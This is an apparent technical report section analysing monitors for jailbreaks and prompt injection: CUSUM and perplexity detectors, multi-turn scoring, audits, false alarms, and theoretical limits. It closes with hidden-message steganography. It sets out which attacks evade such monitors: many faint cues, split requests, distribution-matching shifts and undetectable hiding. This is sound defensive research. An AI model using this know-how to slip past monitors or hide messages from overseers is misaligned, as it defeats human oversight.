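CUSUM works best when the cues are close together. Suppose a text has 1,000 sentences and an attacker raises the scores of 50 consecutive ones by 0.8 standard deviations. At a 1% false-positive rate, a sum test over the whole text catches about 14% of such attacks, while CUSUM with *k* at 0.4 catches about 90%. If the attacker spaces the 50 sentences evenly through the text, the sum test still catches about 14%, but CUSUM catches only about 2% because its running total falls back toward zero between cues.

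The cues in the kettle file run from beginning to end, so neither test has a large advantage. If 200 sentences each lean towards kettle A by 0.2 standard deviations, as assumed earlier, CUSUM with *k* at 0 would catch about 65% of tilted files, compared with 69% for the sum test. CUSUM catches slightly fewer because the highest running total can start and end anywhere, so large totals arise by chance more often.

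### A running total of uncertainty

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, applied CUSUM to readable jailbreak suffixes. Their score was the model's entropy before each token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\log p(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where the sum runs over every token *v* the model could expect next. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible. Perplexity depends on how improbable the actual next token was, whereas entropy depends only on how uncertain the model was before seeing it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reasoned that uncertain positions give an attacker more tokens to choose from without making the text less fluent.

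Their detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions an operator places before every user's message. It computes the median and spread of the entropy over those instructions, uses them to standardise the entropy at each token of the user's message, and runs CUSUM on the standardised values with *k* set to 0. The prompt's score is the highest running total.

The test set for each model contained 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 innocent prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose innocent prompts whose perplexities matched those of the three most fluent attack families, so whole-text perplexity could barely tell the two groups apart, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. The low AUROC comes from this matching, so it doesn't show how well perplexity works on ordinary traffic.

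They judged the detectors mainly by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Whole-text perplexity scored an F1 of 0.67, exactly what flagging every prompt gives when half of them are attacks. The table compares CUSUM with the best perplexity window for each model.

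| Model | Best window, F1 | CUSUM, F1 | Best window, AUROC | CUSUM, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CUSUM had a higher F1 than the best window on every model, though on Vicuna-7B the difference was only 0.001. The standard deviation of its F1 across test splits was 0.04 to 0.11, which on several models is larger than its lead. Raising the allowance *k* from 0 to 0.5 lowered CUSUM's F1 on the two Vicuna models to about 0.7, below that of the best window.

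Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried both scores with both methods on LLaMA-2-7B to find out where the gain came from. The single-token method in this table flags a prompt if any one token scores too high.

| Method | F1 with token improbability | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 |

Accumulating scores raised F1 by 14 points with token improbability, from which perplexity is computed, and by 12 with entropy. Switching from improbability to entropy lowered F1 under both methods, by nearly 6 points under CUSUM. Adding up the scores therefore contributed more to the detector's success than the choice of score. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

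Some of the gain from accumulation may come from text length. With *k* at 0, the highest running total tends to grow as a text gets longer, and each attack was a full request plus a suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the innocent prompts on perplexity, but this doesn't remove differences in length. Alon and Kamfonas had already shown with their classifier that length helps identify this kind of attack.

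A detector with an F1 of 0.82 can also raise many false alarms. In a smaller, separately built test, the detector caught 84% of attacks but also flagged 29% of innocent prompts. The published figures for LLaMA-2-7B on the main test imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%. The test prompts were unusually hard, but these rates are still far too high for a monitor that blocks what it flags.

A first screen that takes little compute can tolerate more false alarms. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, sending only the prompts their detector flagged to LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier. This cut calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard by 42% and kept F1 about the same, though more than half of all prompts still went to the classifier.

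CUSUM's advantage over windows disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one attack family and tested on that family, CUSUM with *k* at 0 scored an average F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windows. These scores are lower partly because each test contained far fewer attacks than innocent prompts, but the comparison is fair.

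All six models are from 2024 or earlier and have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Every attack in the test occupied one continuous stretch of text, which suits CUSUM. On LLaMA-2-7B, no alarm on an attacked prompt came before the suffix began. The kettle file has no such starting point. Entropy is also a poor score for its word choices, because replacing "slow" with "a bit slow" can't affect the model's uncertainty before the changed words, only what it expects after them.

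### Scoring whole conversations

A monitor of conversations can keep a running total over messages instead of tokens. A simpler approach is to average the messages' scores, but an average doesn't rise when suspicious behaviour continues. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves this for any weighted average. If every message scores *s*, then

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s}{\sum_i w_i}=s,$$

however many messages there are. With an alarm threshold of 0.7, a conversation in which every message scores 0.5 will never trigger an alarm, even after a hundred messages.

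Corll's alternative is meant for a proxy, a program between an application and a language model that has to decide quickly without consulting another model. It searches each user message for phrases in several categories, such as claims of authority or attempts to change the assistant's role, and adds up the weights of the categories it finds. The conversation's score is then

$$\text{score}=\text{peak}+0.45\times\text{match ratio}+0.15\times(\text{categories}-1)+\text{bonuses},$$

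capped at 1. The peak is the highest score of any message, the match ratio is the share of messages with at least one match, and "categories" is the number of different categories found. Bonuses apply when the scores rise over three or more messages in a row, or when the user keeps sending nearly the same message.

Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category give a total of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, which triggers an alarm. If only the last of four messages matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is about 0.41 and the conversation passes.

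Despite its name, the formula accumulates very little. The match ratio is an average, so forty suspicious messages in a row score the same 0.95 as four. Innocent messages also lower the ratio. If the four messages above were spread among twelve innocent ones, the score would fall to about 0.61 and the conversation would pass. This fits Corll's account that most of the missed attacks matched only low-weight categories, and in too few messages.

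The formula reached 90.8% recall on 588 attack conversations and a 1.20% false-positive rate on 10,066 innocent ones. The false-positive rate is more informative because nearly all the innocent conversations were real exchanges with ChatGPT. Corll wrote nine of the attacks by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences sorted into four of the detector's own categories. The recall therefore shows that the formula combines matches sensibly, but it is weak evidence of how often real attacks would contain matching phrases.

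Corll also tried two outside collections of attacks in innocuous language, SafeMTData and hh-rlhf. Recall was 0% on both, and Corll left them out of the main results on the grounds that phrase matching can't detect such attacks. Another reason for caution is that Corll reports the same numbers of attacks and innocent conversations for the final test as for the experiment that tuned the weight of 0.45, despite describing the final test data as separate. In the tuning experiment, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8% when that weight rose from 0.375 to 0.4. Two categories have a weight of 0.3, so a conversation that matched one of them in every message reached the threshold of 0.7 once the tuned weight was 0.4.

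### An audit with the opposite result

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, report much worse results for both perplexity filters and running totals. They tested six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using fluent jailbreaks such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what they would expect if that assumption were false.

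Four of the defences alter or delete parts of a prompt. On average, 13.3% of single-message attacks succeeded with no defence, compared with 10.7% to 16.0% with each of these four. All the successful attacks without a defence were against two of the models. One defence deletes text from the end of the prompt and checks what remains. Attack success was the same whether it deleted up to a tenth or up to half of the text, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that the harmful meaning ran through the whole prompt. The prompts resemble faint-cue manipulation in this respect, although a reader could easily recognise the role-play in them.

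The perplexity filter made no detections in 3,000 records, but those records come from only 100 prompts, each tested with six models and five thresholds. A prompt that passes the strictest threshold will also pass the other four, so the extra thresholds add no evidence. With the 100 prompts as the sample, zero detections is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The conclusion still matches the one Alon and Kamfonas reached earlier for human-written jailbreaks.

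The attack success rates in the table are also noisy. Gemma 4 complied with none of the 100 prompts when it had no defence, but with 5% of them in the runs with the perplexity filter. The filter flagged nothing, so it can't have made the model more compliant, and the results must vary by several points from run to run. Most of the differences between the average success rates are smaller than that.

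Pratap and colleagues split harmful requests over four messages and ran a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 of the resulting conversations. The attack succeeded in 2,526 of them, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those, a recall of 12.11%. It also raised 523 alarms in the other 3,474 conversations, which Pratap and colleagues call a false-positive rate of 15.1%. They conclude that alarms were slightly more common on clean conversations than on successful attacks.

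However, the "clean" conversations were those in which the model didn't produce harmful content, so they seem to be failed attacks, which a monitor is right to flag. By the definitions used for the other monitors here, this monitor's recall was 13.8% over all attack conversations, and the audit gives no false-positive rate for innocent ones. The similar alarm rates show that the monitor couldn't predict which attacks would succeed, but not whether it could tell attacks from ordinary conversations.

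The pooled result also combines two monitors, a keyword scorer used for half the records and a language model used for the other half. Pratap and colleagues don't report the two separately, and they call doing so the most important follow-up. If the successful attacks were divided evenly and the language model made all 306 detections, its recall would be about 24%, which is still poor but twice the published figure.

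Pratap and colleagues also did not quite test the monitor they set out to audit. Its designers specified that it should read the whole conversation so far and decide after each message whether to stop the conversation, but not how it should combine evidence from separate messages. Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM for that step because of its theoretical guarantees. The designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own collection of split requests. The low recall in the audit could come from Pratap and colleagues' scorer, their choice of CUSUM, the harder attacks or some combination of the three.

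A running total also gains little from only four messages. If each message shifts the score by *d* standard deviations, a sum test over four messages has a *z* of only 2*d*. To catch 75% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, *d* would have to be 1.5, which is too large a shift to call faint. With 40 messages, a *d* of 0.47 would be enough.

### What a running total needs

These results conflict less than they appear to, because accumulating scores over a longer text helps only if the average score of the attacked parts, μ, is above the innocent average, set here at zero. The same condition applies to the sum test.

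CUSUM is stricter. It subtracts *k* at every step, so the total rises steadily only if μ is greater than *k*. It then reaches the threshold in roughly *h*/(μ − *k*) steps. With *h* at 10 and *k* at 0.25, an average score of 0.5 triggers an alarm after about 40 steps, and an average of 0.3 after about 200. With an average of 0.2, the total keeps falling back to zero, and an alarm occurs only by chance.

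Machine-made suffixes meet this requirement because they raise token improbability and entropy for many tokens in a row. Corll's assembled attacks meet a similar one because their sentences contain the phrases the detector looks for. That detector scored every message in the SafeMTData attacks as zero, so no formula could have turned its scores into an alarm. Pratap and colleagues explain their own result the same way, saying that each message was polite enough to score like an innocent one.

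However, a monitor can miss a signal because of the score it uses, and a better score may find one in the same kind of conversation. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran CUSUM on risk scores computed from a model's internal states and reached an AUROC of 0.915 on SafeMTData, where Corll's phrase matching had caught nothing.

Theory supports this distinction. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case detection delay when false alarms must be rare. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that each score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between attacked and innocent text. On attacked text, the average score is then the relative entropy between the two distributions, which is above zero unless they are identical. So if the scores show no upward trend, either the attack is statistically identical to innocent text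 or the monitor is using the wrong score, and the audit doesn't show which. Alshaalan and Rodrigues claim no such guarantee for their detector, because entropy isn't a likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

When a harmful request is split across messages, each message may add nothing to a running total, because the harm comes from how the messages combine. A running total works better against attacks whose cues add up, provided the score responds to those cues.

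The cues in the kettle file raise perplexity only slightly. In the earlier example, the compiler replaced one token in twenty, which raises the average improbability by only 0.035 nats per token. Suppose the improbability of single tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and the file has 4,000 tokens. A sum test then has a *z* of about 0.9 and catches 7% of tilted files at a 1% false-positive rate. To reach a *z* of 3, the file would need about 47,000 tokens, even if all honest files had the same average perplexity.

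## How much manipulation can natural variation hide?

Honest files differ in topic, style, language and opinion, so they also differ in their average perplexity and their average on any other score. This natural variation limits detection however long the texts are. Most of the calculations so far left it out by treating the parts of every honest file as independent draws from one distribution.

### Differences between documents

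Suppose instead that each innocent document has its own average score, *m*, and that the scores of its *n* parts vary around it:

$$X_i=m+e_i,\qquad m\sim N(0,t^2),\qquad e_i\sim N(0,1).$$

The standard deviation *t* measures how much innocent documents differ from one another. Averaging over more parts shrinks the contribution of the *eᵢ* but leaves *m* unchanged, so the document's mean score has a standard deviation of √(1/*n* + *t*²). If an attack raises the mean by δ, the shift in standard units is

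$$z=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1/n+t^2}}<\frac{\delta}{t}.$$

With 10,000 parts and a δ of 0.03, *z* is 3 when *t* is 0 and about 0.59 when *t* is 0.05. At a 1% false-positive rate, this increase in *t* cuts recall from 75% to 4%. With *t* still at 0.05, extending the text to a million parts would raise *z* only to 0.60.

When *t* is 0.05, two parts of the same document have a correlation of about 0.0025, which nobody would notice by comparing sentences. Yet in documents of more than 400 parts (1/*t*²), *t* contributes more to the variation in the mean than all the differences between parts.

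The sentences in the kettle file lean towards A by 0.2 on average. The table shows how often a sum test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect this lean for several illustrative values of *t*.

| *t* | 200 sentences | 2,000 sentences | Limit for long files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 35% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Natural variation also lets an attacker add more. If scores are independent, an attacker who keeps *z* at 1 can add a total of 100 points across 10,000 scores, or 1,000 points across a million. With *t* at 0.05, the totals rise to about 510 and 50,000. In long texts, the attacker can therefore place cues at a constant rate without becoming noticeably easier to detect.

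If the monitor's designers ignore *t*, it will raise false alarms instead of missing attacks. With *t* at 0.05, a threshold meant to flag 1% of innocent documents would flag 32% of those with 10,000 parts and 48% of those with a million. Higher criticism has the same problem. With 10,000 scores, an innocent document one standard deviation above average would typically have a higher-criticism value of 4 or more, about the alarm level for a 1% false-positive rate.

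A monitor could reduce *t* by comparing similar documents, such as kettle reviews with other kettle reviews, or by adjusting its score for language and topic. But to halve *t*, either method must explain three quarters of the variance between documents. In the example with 10,000 parts, halving *t* would raise *z* to 1.1 and recall to 11%.

### Neighbouring sentences and unknown nulls

Nearby sentences also tend to have similar scores, because they share a subject and a mood. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the variance of the total rises by half. This lowers a *z* of 3 to 2.4, and the monitor needs 50% more text to get back to 3.

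Longer-range dependence weakens detection more. Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, found that short-range dependence has no first-order effect on higher criticism, but that under strong dependence the test behaves as if the data came in large blocks with only one independent score in each. If 10,000 scores formed 400 blocks of 25 identical scores, a sum test looking for a shift of 0.03 would again have a *z* of 0.6. A longer text would still help here because it would add blocks, whereas it would still have only one *m*.

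Correlation can also make detection easier. In *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, Hall and Jin (2010) showed that rare signals are hardest to detect in independent noise, provided the correlation is known and the test uses it. When neighbouring noise values resemble each other, a test can partly predict each one from those around it and subtract the prediction, so an isolated cue stands out more. For example, suppose adjacent scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. By their formula, cues can then be about 23% weaker and still reach the detection boundary. Standard higher criticism doesn't provide this gain because it doesn't use the order of the scores.

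The same subtraction hinders a monitor looking for many faint cues. If every sentence slightly favours kettle A, subtracting a sentence's neighbours removes most of that signal, because they favour kettle A too.

A common remedy for an unknown null distribution has the same drawback. In genetics, test scores often have a different distribution from the one theory predicts, perhaps because of unsuspected variation between genes. Following a suggestion by the statistician Bradley Efron, Donoho and Jin subtract the average of the observed scores from each score and divide by the observed standard deviation. Doing this separately for each document would remove *m*, but also any even shift an attacker had added.

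How much evidence remains after subtracting the average depends on how rare the cues are. Forty cues of strength 2.9 among 10,000 scores raise the average by only 0.012, so subtracting it hardly affects them. With 1,000 cues of strength 0.3, nearly all the evidence was in the average. The cues also spread the scores out slightly, but even if the monitor had the correct innocent spread for comparison, *z* would drop from 3 to about 0.6. Dividing by the observed spread removes that remaining evidence too. Natural variation therefore best hides attacks that use many very weak cues, which are also the attacks that best fit the description of faint-cue manipulation.

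The choice of null distribution can greatly change a p-value. In leukemia data with 3,571 genes, Donoho and Jin obtained a p-value for higher criticism of about 0.00005 when they assumed that the standardised scores were normal, and about 0.01 when they built the null distribution by shuffling the data. Both are evidence of a signal, but a monitor with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would raise an alarm only under the normal assumption.

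A monitor's designers can estimate the null distribution from innocent documents, but the number of documents matters more than the number of sentences. A million sentences from 20 documents give only 20 values of *m*, too few to estimate a threshold that only 1% of innocent documents exceed, unless the designers assume a shape for the distribution.

### When an attacked text matches an honest one

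So far the attacker has shifted randomly chosen documents, some of which end up outside the innocent range. An attacker can do better by choosing a document at one end of the range and moving it to the other. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a simple model in which such a move can't be detected from the features it changes. They were studying why accurate image classifiers are easy to fool, but the model also describes the kettle file well.

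Let *y* be +1 if kettle A is better and −1 if B is better, with equal probability. Each file has one strong feature, *x*₁, and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p,\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p,\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim N(\eta y,1).$$

The weak features are independent given *y*. With 10,000 of them and an η of 0.03, each one alone identifies the better kettle only 51% of the time, but their average identifies it 99.9% of the time. A reader trying to be accurate therefore has good reason to use them.

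Suppose B is better, and an attacker raises each weak feature by 2η, or 0.06. Each feature's distribution shifts from *N*(−0.03, 1) to *N*(0.03, 1), the same distribution it has in honest files where A is better. A reader who averages the features will then be wrong 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accurate classifiers can't avoid this. If a classifier is right with probability at least 1 − δ on unaltered inputs (δ is now an error rate), then against an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η it is right with probability at most

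$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

When *p* is 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only *x*₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn −1 into +1.

No test on the weak features can therefore separate the attacked file from an honest file that favours A, because the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. Any test that flags 1% of honest files favouring A will also flag 1% of attacked files. More text can help a monitor cross the detection boundary described earlier, but it can't help here because the attacker can shift the additional features too.

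Outside knowledge can help, and *x*₁ plays that role in the model. A monitor could flag files in which *x*₁ disagrees with the average of the weak features. They disagree in about 5% of honest files, because *x*₁ is sometimes wrong, and in about 95% of attacked files. For the kettles, *x*₁ could be a laboratory's measurements, the rate at which customers return each model, or a random sample of all the shop's reviews, as long as the compiler can't alter it. Knowing who compiled the file and how they chose the reviews would also help.

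Other researchers have questioned how far the model applies to images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shifted inputs aren't proper adversarial examples under its own definition. This objection is about terminology, and a monitor still can't tell the altered input from an honest one. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict in image classification, because closely similar images from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets. That is less reassuring for reviews, since opinions about two kettles form a continuous range and a small change in wording can move a file along it.

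### Honest one-sided writing

Advocates and enthusiasts make the same small choices of wording and order as the kettle compiler, without thinking about AI assistants. If enough honest files have this kind of slant, a test on the text can measure it but can't show whether it came from enthusiasm or an attempt to steer a model.

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) draws on OpenAI's own experience to describe prompt injection attacks that increasingly resemble social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people through plausible stories. OpenAI writes that a program sorting inputs into malicious and ordinary faces "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. It recommends limiting what a misled agent can do, for example by asking the user to confirm before the agent sends private information elsewhere.

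OpenAI gives no detection rates, and its example is an email with explicit instructions hidden among routine business, so this is indirect evidence about faint cues. The kettle file is harder to detect in one respect, because every review in it is true and there is no lie for fact-checking to expose.

Spam offers a partial test of how classifiers treat one-sided writing that isn't an attack on a model. Shi and colleagues ran a general safety classifier on spam emails containing no injected instructions. It raised false alarms in 31.1% of cases in the tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% in the tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They suspect the spam resembled the harmful content the classifier was trained on. If so, the classifier was responding to a real feature of the emails, but not the one it was being used to detect.

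An operator could flag all strongly slanted text, whatever its origin, and warn the user instead of blocking it. Honest advocacy would then count as a correct detection. But the monitor would be detecting slant rather than manipulation, and it would interrupt users often on any channel full of reviews, advertisements or opinion pieces.

### Thresholds that don't transfer

A threshold set on one collection of texts can have a very different false-positive rate on another. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) scored conversations by how far they drift from their starting topic, how much sensitive information they accumulate, and whether the model's refusals weaken. A threshold of 0.018 caught at least 90% of gradual attacks in the CoSafe collection, but it also flagged all 120 of the innocent conversations they took from ShareGPT, a collection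 of real chats.

The attacks in CoSafe all had three user messages, while the comparison conversations had one. A conversation with one message can't drift, so the drift score could separate the groups by length alone. When Mishra and colleagues compared attacks with innocent chats of the same length, the AUROC was 0.083, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because ordinary users changed topics more than the attackers did.

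New thresholds of 0.643 and 0.994, set on two versions of another benchmark, produced no alarms in 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. That doesn't show that the new thresholds fixed the monitor, because the 0.994 threshold would also have missed all 750 CoSafe attacks, none of which scored above 0.688. A threshold set for 90% recall flagged two thirds of the innocent conversations in its own benchmark, which were on the same topics as the attacks.

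A trained scorer did better, but with lower recall. When Mishra and colleagues set its threshold to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged 80% of ShareGPT conversations. When they raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of those conversations, it caught 64% of the benchmark's attacks.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with jailbreak detectors. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then tried the detectors on prompts from real users. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal states and one windowed perplexity filter on each of four models. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the false-positive rate on WildChat, a set of real prompts, was above 5%. The table gives the perplexity filter's results, with recall averaged over 12 types of jailbreak. ToxicChat is another set of real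 prompts.

| Model | False positives, ToxicChat | False positives, WildChat | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3 | 12.2% | 16.4% | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Mistral | 13.8% | 16.6% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Vicuna | 17.4% | 16.4% | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought false positives on that set back to about 5%, but cut recall on every model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter caught between 9% and 17% of attacks on average.

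The small calibration set explains some, but not most, of the excess. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could plausibly raise a nominal 5% rate to about 9%. Thresholds also transferred better between the two sets of real prompts than from curated instructions to either set, so an operator should calibrate on its own traffic.

Even a small error in the threshold can make a detector miss many attacks if their scores are similar. For one internal-state detector on Llama-2, recall on one type of jailbreak went from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

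### False alarms by type of text

A monitor can also wrongly flag some kinds of ordinary text much more often than others. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of tools that AI agents use, such as calendar searches and customer records. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for two benchmarks with no attacker present, so every output was harmless. False-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%.

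One widely available detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but it flagged 30.1% of instruction-free tool outputs on one benchmark and 66.9% on the other. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. False alarms accumulate over a task because an agent usually reads several outputs. On the first benchmark, ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks.

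The subject of a text also affects how often detectors flag it by mistake. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its own test data flagged about a third of innocent prompts related to security. A simpler detector flagged 25.2% of innocent legal text. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of innocent prompts that contained words typical of attacks, and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 19% and 13%.

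Shire and Kim chose prompts that were likely to cause false alarms, so their rates aren't estimates for ordinary traffic. But they tried every threshold on the detectors they had trained, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on security prompts from public sources, because innocent and malicious scores overlapped too much. They tested only English. The perplexity filters discussed earlier had trouble with other languages, so an operator with international traffic would need to measure false positives separately for each language.

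Better detectors can overcome much of this variation when the attack is an explicit command, but the kettle file contains no explicit commands. In Liu's tests, several newer detectors flagged fewer than 1% of harmless tool outputs on both benchmarks. The best, Horizon-Labs, was trained on text resembling what agents read. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 82.2% of injected commands on one benchmark and 100% on the other.

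### When attacks are rare

Even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of inputs are attacks, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. A million inputs contain 100 attacks, of which the monitor catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. If one input in 100 were an attack, 48% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, so the share of real alarms depends heavily on how common attacks are on a channel.

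The table shows what a lower false-positive rate would require if one input in 10,000 is an attack. The last column gives the smallest rise in a document's mean score that a sum test could detect 90% of the time when *t* is 0.05, regardless of the document's length.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real | Rise in mean score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
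| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 0.22 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 0.25 |

The rise of 0.03 in the first example is only one-sixth to one-eighth of the rise required for detection. The required rises are based on the assumption that the averages of innocent documents follow a normal distribution. If extreme averages are more common than that distribution predicts, the attacker can hide even more manipulation. The designers would need well over 10,000 innocent documents to check a false-positive rate of 0.01% without assuming a shape for the distribution.

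A second check can remove many false alarms, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If one text monitor wrongly flags an enthusiastic review, another probably will too. Suppose the second check instead compares the file with outside evidence, has the kettle model's 95% recall and 5% false-positive rate, and makes errors independent of the monitor's. Of the 10,089 alarms, it would keep about 86 of the 90 real ones and 500 of the 9,999 false ones, so about 15% of the remaining alarms would be real.

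## Can an attack leave no signature at all?

In the model that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, no test on the weak features can tell an attacked file from an honest one that favours kettle A, because the two have the same distribution. Few real attacks would match honest text so exactly, but the distance between the two distributions still limits how well any monitor can detect the attack.

### Distances between honest and attacked text

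Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions *P* and *Q* give to the same event *E*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{E}\,|P(E)-Q(E)|.$$

The total variation distance between the distributions of honest texts and attacks is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. Flagging a text is an event, so a monitor's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.1, a monitor that flags 1% of honest texts catches at most 11% of attacks.

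Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the distance between two distributions is 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.595. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55. The theorem comes from research on telling machine-written text from human writing, but it holds for any two distributions. For the scores of single kettle sentences, which lean towards A by 0.2 standard deviations, the distance is 0.08 and the limit is 0.577. The actual AUROC was 0.56.

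Another common measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the relative entropy used earlier to compare scoring models:

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is also 0 only for identical distributions, and it adds up over independent parts, so 200 sentences have 200 times the divergence of one. If *P* is honest text and *Q* is attacked text, any monitor with false-positive rate *F* and recall *R* must satisfy

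$$F\log\frac{F}{R}+(1-F)\log\frac{1-F}{1-R}\le D(P\|Q).$$

At low false-positive rates, divergence can give a tighter limit on recall than total variation. A single kettle sentence has a divergence of 0.02, which caps recall at 4.4% when the false-positive rate is 1%. The total variation limit is 9%, and the best test on that score achieves 1.7%.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a small distance makes detection hard only when the detector sees a single sample. As the number of independent samples grows, the distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. If single samples are a distance δ apart, the number needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples the number of samples needed. In the kettle file, 200 independent sentences raise the distance from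 0.08 to 0.84.

But honest files naturally vary in their average lean, so sentences in the same file aren't independent. If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the distance between honest and tilted files is 0.36 with 200 sentences and can't exceed 0.38 however long the files are. This limit applies to every test on these scores, not only the sum test.

Chakraborty and colleagues' example was a social media account with many posts, and a monitor could likewise collect several files from one compiler. With ten files of 200 sentences each, recall would rise from 8% to 74% at a 1% false-positive rate, if honest compilers' averages vary independently from file to file. An honest compiler who likes kettle A would break that assumption by favoring it in every file.

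### Perfect hiding

More samples don't help if the distance is exactly zero. Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding messages, have studied this case in detail. In their standard example, two prisoners want to plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. If the letters with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, the hiding is perfectly secure and the warden can only guess.

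Perfect hiding is possible if the sender knows the distribution of innocent text. Suppose a machine ends each line of a log with or without a full stop, with equal probability. An encrypted message looks equally random, so the sender can use its bits to choose the full stops without changing the distribution. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, proved that for independent symbols with a known distribution, the hidden message can grow in proportion to the text. The sender and receiver need a shared secret key.

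A sender who doesn't know the distribution can search through genuine messages instead. The two prisoners agree on a function that turns any letter into a short string of bits, and the sender looks for an innocent letter that gives the right string. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford) develops a version that no efficient test can detect, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The average number of tries doubles with each added bit, from about two for one bit to about a million for 20. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) proves that senders who can only sample from the source cannot avoid this exponential growth.

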